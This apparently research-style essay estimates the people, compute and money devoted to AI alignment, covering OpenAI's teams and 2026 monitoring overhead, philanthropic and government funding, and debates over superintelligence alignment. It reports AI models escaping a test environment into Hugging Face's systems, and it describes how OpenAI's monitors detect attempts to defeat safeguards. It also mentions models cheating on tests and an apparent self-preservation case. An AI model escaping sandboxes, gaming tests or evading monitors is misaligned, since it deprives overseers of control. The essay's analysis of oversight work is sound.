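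About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never came close to getting even the modest version, 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its compute came from the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and then the bulk at the end.

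All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and the sources agreed that it was short, though they differed on the cause. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, only Sutskever had enough influence to win the team its share, so the allocation depended on one executive's standing as well as on a published promise.

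### Why monitoring costs are a different kind of 20%

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models in training. The overhead was about 20%, the same figure as before but measured against a different total. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the monitoring system works.

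Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within half an hour that the alarm is false.

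OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) that involve tools, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to produce the output being monitored.

That base is much smaller than all of a company's compute. If a company used 1,000 units of compute and monitored 200 of them, monitoring would use another 40 units, or 4% of the original total. OpenAI's post doesn't state the monitored share, so readers can't convert the 20% into a fraction of the company's budget.

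A larger difference is that monitoring protects only the training run or task it covers, while research produces methods that people can reuse with little extra compute. If OpenAI doubled its training with tools, the compute it uses for monitoring would roughly double without anybody learning anything new. A good research result might even reduce the compute that monitoring needs, so a fall from 20% to 10% could be a sign of progress.

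The R in the k/R rule should therefore include the engineers who design better detectors but not the chips that run them, just as a count of medical research leaves out the running costs of a hospital. Researchers can also study the incidents that the system records. The cost of monitoring may encourage more of this research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI keeps any savings.

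The monitoring has an advantage in durability over the Superalignment promise. A manager could refuse the Superalignment team's request for chips without delaying training. Under the 2026 rules, training with tools on the most capable models is not supposed to run without the monitoring. But OpenAI wrote those rules and can change them.

### The teams that closed

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The company moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. At that size, the team would have supplied 100 person-years of work over the planned four years, but it supplied about 22. It had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

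Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left the company by August, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to later ones. The company also said it had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this arrangement, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A researcher who sits with the people training a model can get a fix into it sooner, but may also report to a manager with a launch date to meet. In 2026, Kolter said that other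 teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI readiness, another dissolved team. This suggests that part of the effort survived, though it doesn't show how much.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 matters much less, despite the team's name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained that mission to employees and the public and worked to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. The second task could have had some bearing on safety, but this was not a technical alignment team, and closing it removes few if any people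 from the counts above.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson denied this to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team, but they agree on much of how it works. Senior staff in existing teams now each handle one type of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

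According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, Brockman defended the change as a deeper integration of research, safety, security and model development. OpenAI had defended the end of Superalignment in much the same way. The change makes almost no difference to a head count, but it could make the work worse if a danger falls between two specialities or if nobody below Jain has an overview of all of it.

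These cases are evidence that OpenAI's safety teams are short-lived, and weaker evidence about how many people do safety work. A forecast of R should therefore rely more on how many people a company employs for this work than on what it has announced for the next four years. All the cases come from OpenAI, which may reflect the attention journalists pay to it, so we shouldn't assume that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are more stable.

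### Resignations, dismissals and hiring

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote a post about it that drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon feared that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

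Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so his departure was a loss to capabilities research rather than to safety. It is better evidence of discontent at Anthropic than of shrinking safety work there, especially as several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, interpreted the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent, but did not identify the three as safety researchers. Even if they were, losing three people would be a small loss. It would do more damage if other employees became afraid to report problems, which a head count would not show.

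Curi's account also shows why companies may find it hard to abandon safety work altogether. Top researchers are scarce, and some are willing to criticise their employers in public. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Both explanations may be right. But staff pressure works only while companies badly need those particular people, and it doesn't guarantee any one team's budget.

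Departures are also few compared with new hires. According to Zeki's figures for 2025, reported by Nolan, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. At Google DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, so its staff was still growing. These figures cover all research and advanced engineering roles. If safety staff come and go at similar rates, a few resignations cannot offset the hiring, although the loss of Sutskever suggests that one senior departure can weaken a team far more than the person's salary would indicate.

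Some of this hiring only moves people between companies. A quarter of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026) reports that OpenAI filled a safety job advertised at that salary in February 2026 by recruiting from Anthropic. The salary shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for safety expertise, but if the new employee did similar work at Anthropic, the hire didn't increase the number of people in the field.

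### What a delay is worth

A company can also commit to safety by taking more time before it releases a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. But in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which its own rules require stricter safeguards. It delayed the release as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

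OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. These were real sacrifices for a company in a race, and harder to fake than setting up a new team, but they were fairly short. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI began to release Astra, the first model it had rated critical for cybersecurity risk, in early September, about four weeks after the announcement. Later that month, the company went further and shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

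In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and one of its managers called the company "deliberately more conservative" about the release. It also called for a global pause in AI development that month. Constantin reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A company can consistently favour a pause that binds everyone and refuse one that binds only itself, but only the second would have required Anthropic to give anything up in August.

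Even a short delay can be valuable, because it can give the whole field more time before a dangerous system is built. Two extra weeks for the 604 technical researchers in McAleese's count come to about 23 person-years, slightly more than Superalignment supplied in total. The field gains this time only if the pause postpones the dangerous system by two weeks, which it won't if a competitor would have built one first or if OpenAI makes up the lost time later.

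## How much governments and philanthropies spend

Researchers outside the frontier companies depend mostly on donors and governments for their salaries and computing power. By Farquhar's and Hilton's estimates, spending on AI safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to about $50 million in 2020. Manifund, a platform for small grants, publishes a guide to donors called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its figures for 13 funders total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Much less than these totals goes to aligning individual AI systems in any one year.

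### Coefficient Giving

More than half of the expected 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Longterm Wiki, the organization spent about $336 million on AI safety up to 2024, or 12% of its giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

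Those figures cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the organisations they join. The technical part used to be small. Longterm Wiki lists $28 million in recorded technical grants for 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. That leaves about $9 million for all other technical work, although the public records are incomplete. According to Longterm Wiki, the foundation invited technical proposals in 2025 with a budget of roughly $40 million for 21 research areas, an average of about $2 million each. It offered more if the proposals were good enough.

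Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire and plan. It took 12 days from first discussing an institute with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, to approve $10 million for it. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, so some of the growth in spending reflects higher spending per researcher rather than more researchers.

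### Government programmes

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries had competed for the money. The projects range from mathematics to economics. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control.

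The £27 million fund (about $36 million) combines public and private money. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several foundations. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. If the first 60 projects used the whole fund, they would get £450,000 each on average.

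Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has allocated £59 million in total to Safeguarded AI, a multi-year programme. It began in 2024 to build an AI system that would check mathematically whether another system's actions were harmless. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the planned prototype and turned to verification tools that companies could use.

The safety institutes' budgets are harder to compare. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. These were start-up sums, so they are a poor guide to spending in 2026. The institutes also spend part of their budgets on work on misuse.

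American agencies also pay for university research. AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned).

### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution had started in June under the name Sequent. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant the foundation's biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The two organisations went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks.

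Resolution will receive a base of $108 million. A further $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and to shared services the field relies on. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results.

Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to use AI models for part of the reasoning, because it thinks companies are building dangerous systems too fast for rigorous research to keep up. Most of the money will presumably go on salaries and computing, though it doesn't plan any large training runs. It pays well above nonprofit and academic rates but won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

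The announcement gives no period for the grant, so a yearly figure requires an assumption. Two other large grants from Coefficient Giving suggest a plausible range. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misaligned models, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three. On those periods, Resolution would have:

> over two years: $54 million a year from the base, or $80 million with the conditional part
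>
> over three years: $36 million a year from the base, or $53 million with the conditional part

Even the lowest of these figures is more than all the technical safety grants recorded for Open Philanthropy in 2024, and four times the portion of those grants that did not go to evaluations. The policy brief for French officials puts the yearly budgets of three groups that study the mathematics of alignment at $1 million, $500,000 and $100,000. Resolution would spend more than 20 times their combined total, although it will also run experiments, which cost more than theory.

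The brief also reports that Resolution is aiming for 40 to 80 full-time staff. That would add 7 to 13% to McAleese's technical count if everyone came from outside the field and did research. Some will surely come from other safety groups, and some of the new jobs are in operations.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funders, including companies | $1.75 million | 2014 | Reducing existential risk from superintelligence |
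| All funders, including companies | $6.6 million | 2016 | Same |
| All funders | About $50 million | 2020 | Reducing the worst risks from AI |
| Coefficient Giving | About $336 million | Total up to 2024 | AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | Committed in 2024 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Committed in 2025 | Same |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments in 2026 | Same |
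| Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Unstated | Alignment research |
| Coefficient Giving, to Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Control and other technical research |
| ARIA | £59 million | Whole programme, from 2024 | Mathematical verification of AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | £27 million | Raised between July 2025 and February 2026 | Alignment research |
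| Canadian government | C$50 million | Five years | Its safety institute |

Coefficient Giving's totals include the grants to Resolution and Redwood, so adding up the column would count them twice.

### How totals go wrong

Adding up figures from press releases can also count the same money more than once. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others had committed that amount in 2025. Those funders report the same money as their own giving. The AI Safety Fund also backed FAR.AI. AI developers and philanthropies set up this pool of over $10 million in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A dollar that a company paid into the pool could therefore appear in three announcements.

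Manifund acknowledges that its table counts some money twice but doesn't think this matters much, which seems right. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, got $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, and the Lightcone Commons grant round passes on money from several other donors. But even if all the money expected from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund itself in 2026 came from elsewhere in the table, the $1.85 billion total would fall by only $64 million, or 3.5%.

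Public records can also omit spending. In late 2025 a commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suspected that Coefficient Giving's grants database was missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The gap remained a year later. According to Manifund, the foundation's two relevant funds listed about $287 million for the first ten months of 2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. The Resolution grant was among the missing entries.

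Treating multi-year commitments as yearly spending causes a much larger error. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI add up to $298 million, nearly a third of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If Resolution's grant lasts three years, the three organisations will together spend about $111 million a year, or $94 million if the conditional part isn't paid. Similarly, the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

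Other money counts as AI safety funding but has little to do with alignment. Epoch AI, for example, mainly collects data on AI progress. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis, another foundation with a target of about $100 million, mostly funds policy work and safety organisations in Asia and Europe.

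Adding up the grants that are clearly for alignment gives a rough minimum for outside spending on it. Resolution would account for $36 million to $53 million a year over three years, Redwood for $35 million a year, and the Alignment Project for $18 million a year if it spends its money over two years. The total is about $90 million to $105 million a year. The true figure is higher because this total leaves out many smaller grants, though Redwood's work on control is only partly alignment in the strict sense.

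On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field that spends $100 million a year scores 6 points for neglectedness. McAleese's figure of 604 technical researchers gives almost the same score, 6.4, while the $6.6 million spent in 2016 gives 8.4. Mistaking the full $1.85 billion for yearly alignment spending would lower the score to about 3.5 and make alignment look far more crowded than it is.

### Comparing safety money with company money

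The policy brief for French officials puts worldwide AI safety funding at less than 1% of the money that frontier companies raise from investors each year. If the cost of building data centres is added, the ratio is 1 to 500. The safety figure includes an estimate of what the companies spend on safety.

The brief gives a ratio of 1 safety researcher to 14 company employees. At that ratio, the companies have at least 7 times as much investors' money per employee as the safety field has funding per researcher, or about 36 times as much if data centres are included. Hardware probably explains most of this difference. Companies buy chips both to train their models and to run them for paying customers. If a company built another data centre to serve more customers, the 1 to 500 ratio would get worse even though alignment had become no harder and no researcher had lost funding.

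Company investment, like the number of capabilities researchers, is not part of the R in k/R. A mathematician working on alignment may need little more than a salary and some access to AI models. But OpenAI says that some alignment research requires frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which independent researchers often cannot get. The ratio is good evidence that companies can outbid nonprofits for people and chips, but poor evidence of how much alignment research the world needs. Comparing research salaries and the computing used for experiments on each side would be more useful, but companies mostly keep those figures private.

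The "less than 1%" figure may also be out of date. Safety funding of $1.85 billion would be less than 1% of what frontier companies raise from investors in 2026 only if they raised more than $185 billion that year. They can raise very large sums, and Anthropic alone raised $30 billion in its February round, according to Longterm Wiki. The comparison also overstates safety's share, because the $1.85 billion includes commitments for several years.

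### Promised money

Donors do not always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived, and the promise is no longer on the foundation's website.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is by far the largest possible new donor. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, and Manifund counts none of this as AI safety funding.

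The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", without a deadline. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year, some of it counting towards the $25 billion. That first billion also has to cover jobs and community programmes. In June 2026 Zaremba, the head of its resilience programme, said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas. Only one of these, the safety of AI models, includes alignment. An equal split would give that area about $33 million. By November the foundation had still not published a list of recipients.

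Payments are smaller. Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy, reports that by late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. In December the Chinese business news site TMTPost reported approvals of $1 billion over eight months and payments of several hundred million. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is therefore a guess about the resilience programme and could easily be too high.

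The estimates for Anthropic's shareholders are even less certain. Longterm Wiki models $27 billion to $76 billion in eventual donations from shareholders sympathetic to effective altruism, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. This total is spread over many years and isn't a pledge. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year. At 5% it would be $2 billion, more than Manifund expects from all its funders in 2026.

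Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on the companies' own value. A crash in AI shares would shrink both the OpenAI Foundation's assets and the fortunes of Anthropic's donors. It would probably also slow AI development, so researchers would have more time but less money. Donors with AI shares may also be reluctant to fund work that could hurt the companies. Some funders try to avoid this conflict. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and its main donors by default give a malaria charity any shares they acquire by investing in AI safety companies.

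## How much of the work aims at more capable systems

AI safety grants can fund filters for today's chatbots or proofs about systems that nobody has built yet. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner complained that too few people worked on aligning superhuman systems. A June 2026 forum post made almost the same complaint about a much larger field. Whether the complaint is right depends on which work counts as aligning superhuman systems.

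### Five kinds of safety work

A rough way to sort projects is to ask how much of their value would survive if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

*Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of safety research, describes safeguards against misuse as layers of defence around a finished model. They include classifiers, small programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that their team at Google DeepMind helped build such defences for Gemini, the company's main family of models. The team worked on probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Most of this work falls outside single-system alignment because the harmful aim belongs to a person.

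Production alignment, which means making the models a company ships or is about to ship behave as intended, would keep most of its value. The original version of Arb Research's catalogue, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, gives the example of inoculation prompting. A model that learns to misbehave in a small way during training, for instance by cheating on a test, can become more inclined to misbehave in general. Developers therefore instruct the model to misbehave in that way during training and remove the instruction afterwards, which makes the model less likely to pick up cheating as a habit.

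Research that measures and explains misalignment would keep part of its value. To measure it, OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). When a model at Google DeepMind seemed to be trying to preserve itself, researchers investigated and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Research on control aims to limit the damage from bad behaviour, but it fits best in this category because it depends on catching that behaviour.

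Methods meant to scale to superintelligence would lose most of their value. The best-known is debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who can't find a flaw alone can recognise it when the opponent points it out. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so the opponent knows the argument is wrong somewhere but can't tell where.

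Google DeepMind's researchers published a version called prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The opponent gives a probability that each step is true, instead of having to choose one step to attack. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the opponent gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion. To defend the conclusion, the dishonest debater would have to show which probability is unreasonable, and its own obfuscation prevents that.

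Theory that seeks guarantees would lose nearly all its practical value. Resolution, for example, aims to prove that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low, given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms. They have none for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to find any. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

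A project belongs in the category that matches its purpose, whatever technique it uses. Probes came out of research on understanding models, but a probe that blocks requests for help with a weapon counts as a misuse safeguard.

### The "almost nobody" dispute

*PSA* has two authors, who both work on AI safety but, as they point out, not on alignment. They wrote the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligence. In the original title, they said that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called that title "unnecessarily provocative", and it now refers to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment".

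Their list of such people was short. It consisted of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory nonprofit; "probably" Resolution, which had launched the day before under its earlier name; the parts of Google DeepMind that study debate and agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems); and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They gave no total, but ARC has 6 to 10 researchers and the DeepMind groups are only part of a team of perhaps 40 to 70, so the list probably came to a few dozen people.

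They classed most of the remaining work as indirect, including tests of dangerous capabilities, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations. They thought research on understanding misalignment should perhaps partly count, and that some production alignment might also help with superintelligence. They took no position on whether the field had its priorities wrong.

According to the longest reply, a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which is fewer than one might think but "still far from 'almost nobody'". The reply appears to be by Paul Christiano, whose ideas ARC works on, since another commenter credits him with the argument. Christiano counted research on supervising stronger systems, on interpretability, and on how honesty or cheating carries over from training to new situations. He thought that excluding incremental work because it might not scale indefinitely would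 stretch the definition of alignment work. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might even suggest "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them.

Christiano had little to gain from this, because ARC was at the top of the authors' list. He also agreed with part of their complaint. He thought machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists all underrated foundational work, and that there was a real chance incremental methods would stop working once AI began to improve itself rapidly.

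| Kind of work | Example | *PSA* | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Probes that detect harmful requests | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Production alignment | Inoculation prompting | Indirect, though some might help | Counted |
| Measuring and understanding misalignment | Explaining apparent self-preservation | Perhaps counted in part | Counted, as a somewhat separate kind |
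| Methods meant to scale | Debate | Counted | Counted |
| Theory that seeks guarantees | ARC's research | Counted | Counted |

The two sides agree almost entirely on what people are working on. Both think that many people work on existing models and few on methods meant to work at any level of capability. They disagree about the second and third rows of the table, which cover most of the people.

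Other commenters found the boundary hard to apply. One asked whether it covered methods that would work for any AI, however capable, or methods for the earliest superintelligent systems. Aligning only the earliest ones might be much easier, and it might be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. This commenter also pointed out that debate doesn't scale indefinitely and only produces rewards for training, so a strict reading would exclude it from the list. Another described ARC's research as an ambitious form of interpretability and asked why people who build on existing interpretability tools didn't count as well. Several named groups missing from the list, such as Softmax, AE Studio and MIRI, which still has a very small alignment team. Adding these would still leave the list far short of a few hundred.

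Christiano counts incremental work because he expects it to help with superhuman systems, while someone who expects it to fail there has good reason to leave it out. The choice of R for this problem therefore depends on a prediction about which methods will carry over, and that prediction can change R about tenfold.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's main team for existential risk used to work much as *PSA* might have recommended. According to Shah and Farquhar, it favoured conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It avoided the Gemini teams' current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It has since changed its approach, mainly because it now expects today's models to resemble the ones that will speed up AI research.

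Deep Alignment, a fairly new group, looks for projects that are likely to generalise to later systems, then works with the Gemini teams to get them into products. It has studied which parts of post-training (the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text) give Gemini its safety properties. It has also studied why simple filters on the training data fail to improve those properties, and whether training on synthetic documents can instil good principles.

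The interpretability researchers made a similar move. They had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. After mostly negative results on practical tasks, they shifted most of their effort to problems where they could measure progress directly, which led some of them to work on probes against misuse.

DeepMind also continues to work on more capable systems. Its team for amplified oversight, its name for scalable oversight, now spends most of its effort on debate experiments that it has not yet published. The team has also tested how AI can help human raters check facts in AI-written answers. Evidence found by an AI helped the raters a lot. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and stated confidence, they could come to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. This is a problem for any plan in which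 weaker judges rely on a stronger system's help.

The same team developed MONA, a training method for multi-step tasks. Ordinary training can reward a model for a harmless-looking early step that sets up a later cheat. MONA bases the reward for each step only on how promising an overseer thinks it is, so a model gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't understand. Other researchers at the company proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. Some are also preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

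*Google Deepmind*, a page in Arb Research's catalogue, lists 14 outputs from 2025. Going by their titles and subjects, eight measure or explain how models behave, two are about production alignment, one is about misuse, and one, MONA, is a method meant to scale to more capable systems. The other two are overviews of the company's plans. One in 14 is surely too low an estimate of the effort spent on scalable methods, because the list leaves out prover-estimator debate and the unpublished experiments. But even if those doubled or tripled the share, most of the output would still be about existing models.

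### Resolution's charge against the companies

Resolution argued in its launch post that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Companies can observe how a model behaves in training and in tests, but they need to know how it will behave on long tasks in the outside world, where they can't control the conditions. Resolution thinks that trial and error produces methods that work but doesn't show when they will fail, and that theory could give reason for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence.

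Resolution doesn't think any one theoretical idea is likely to succeed. It plans to pursue several ideas within one organisation, so that partial success with one idea can fill a gap in another. For instance, debate might be safe when both sides argue as well as possible, but that doesn't help if training never produces debaters that good. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system picks up from its training, could help predict whether it will. Researchers in separate organisations might swap ideas every six months, which would allow only six exchanges if superintelligence were three years away.

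Combining theory with experiments should also make it safer to leave much of the research to AI models, because a mistaken result would have to get past two different checks. Resolution admits that automation may not work in time, and that its proofs will be about simplified cases, so even a formal proof would leave doubts for experiments to reduce.

Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. No large theory organisation existed in alignment before it, and in its view none of the small ones had yet changed how companies build frontier models. It chose to stay independent partly so that it could speak more loudly if it found that alignment is very hard. It also feared that researchers inside a company would drift towards urgent work on current models, and it sees the same danger for itself. Experienced researchers are scarce, so as Resolution grows it may recruit people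 other groups need.

The companies have mostly responded by describing their own work. A month after the launch, DeepMind published an account of its work on debate, control, interpretability and agency, which is more than a couple of approaches. DeepMind also argues that work on current models is a way to align later ones. Arb Research's catalogue lists 13 safety-related teams at Anthropic, including one for scalable alignment led by Leike, who previously led Superalignment at OpenAI.

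The charge applies more to OpenAI. In late 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment there and no public alignment agenda, only one researcher's personal views. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organizes the company's safety work by the stages of a model's life: secure test environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. All of this is for models that OpenAI has or is building. OpenAI argues for such work on the grounds that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it, and that only existing models can be measured.

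The number of teams doesn't settle whether the problem is neglected, because 13 teams can all rely on the same assumption. If methods developed on current models stop working on superhuman ones, production alignment, monitoring and much of interpretability could fail together. In that sense Resolution's criticism seems largely right, with DeepMind's theoretical work as a partial exception. But outsiders may not be better placed to do the missing research. One commenter under *PSA* noted that companies now share less, and that outsiders have less influence and less access to large models, especially for training them. Resolution accepts that some problems are best tackled inside the companies and expects to work with them on particular projects.

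### How many people seek guarantees

The policy brief for French officials gives staffing estimates for five programmes that try to build safety into AI by design.

| Programme | Researchers | Aim | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6 to 10 | Explaining neural networks automatically, to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe | Recent advances, no completion date |
| CORAL | 2 or 3 full-time | New mathematics for controlling what an AI learns to value | Steady, with very uncertain timing |
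| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 8 to 12 | AI that knows it is unsure what people want and learns it from them | A 2025 prototype that doesn't apply to frontier models |
| LawZero | 15 | An AI that predicts but never acts, used to block harmful actions by other systems | Prototype under development |
| Safeguarded AI | 50 | Originally, an AI that would check other systems' actions mathematically | Turned to verification tools in November 2025 |

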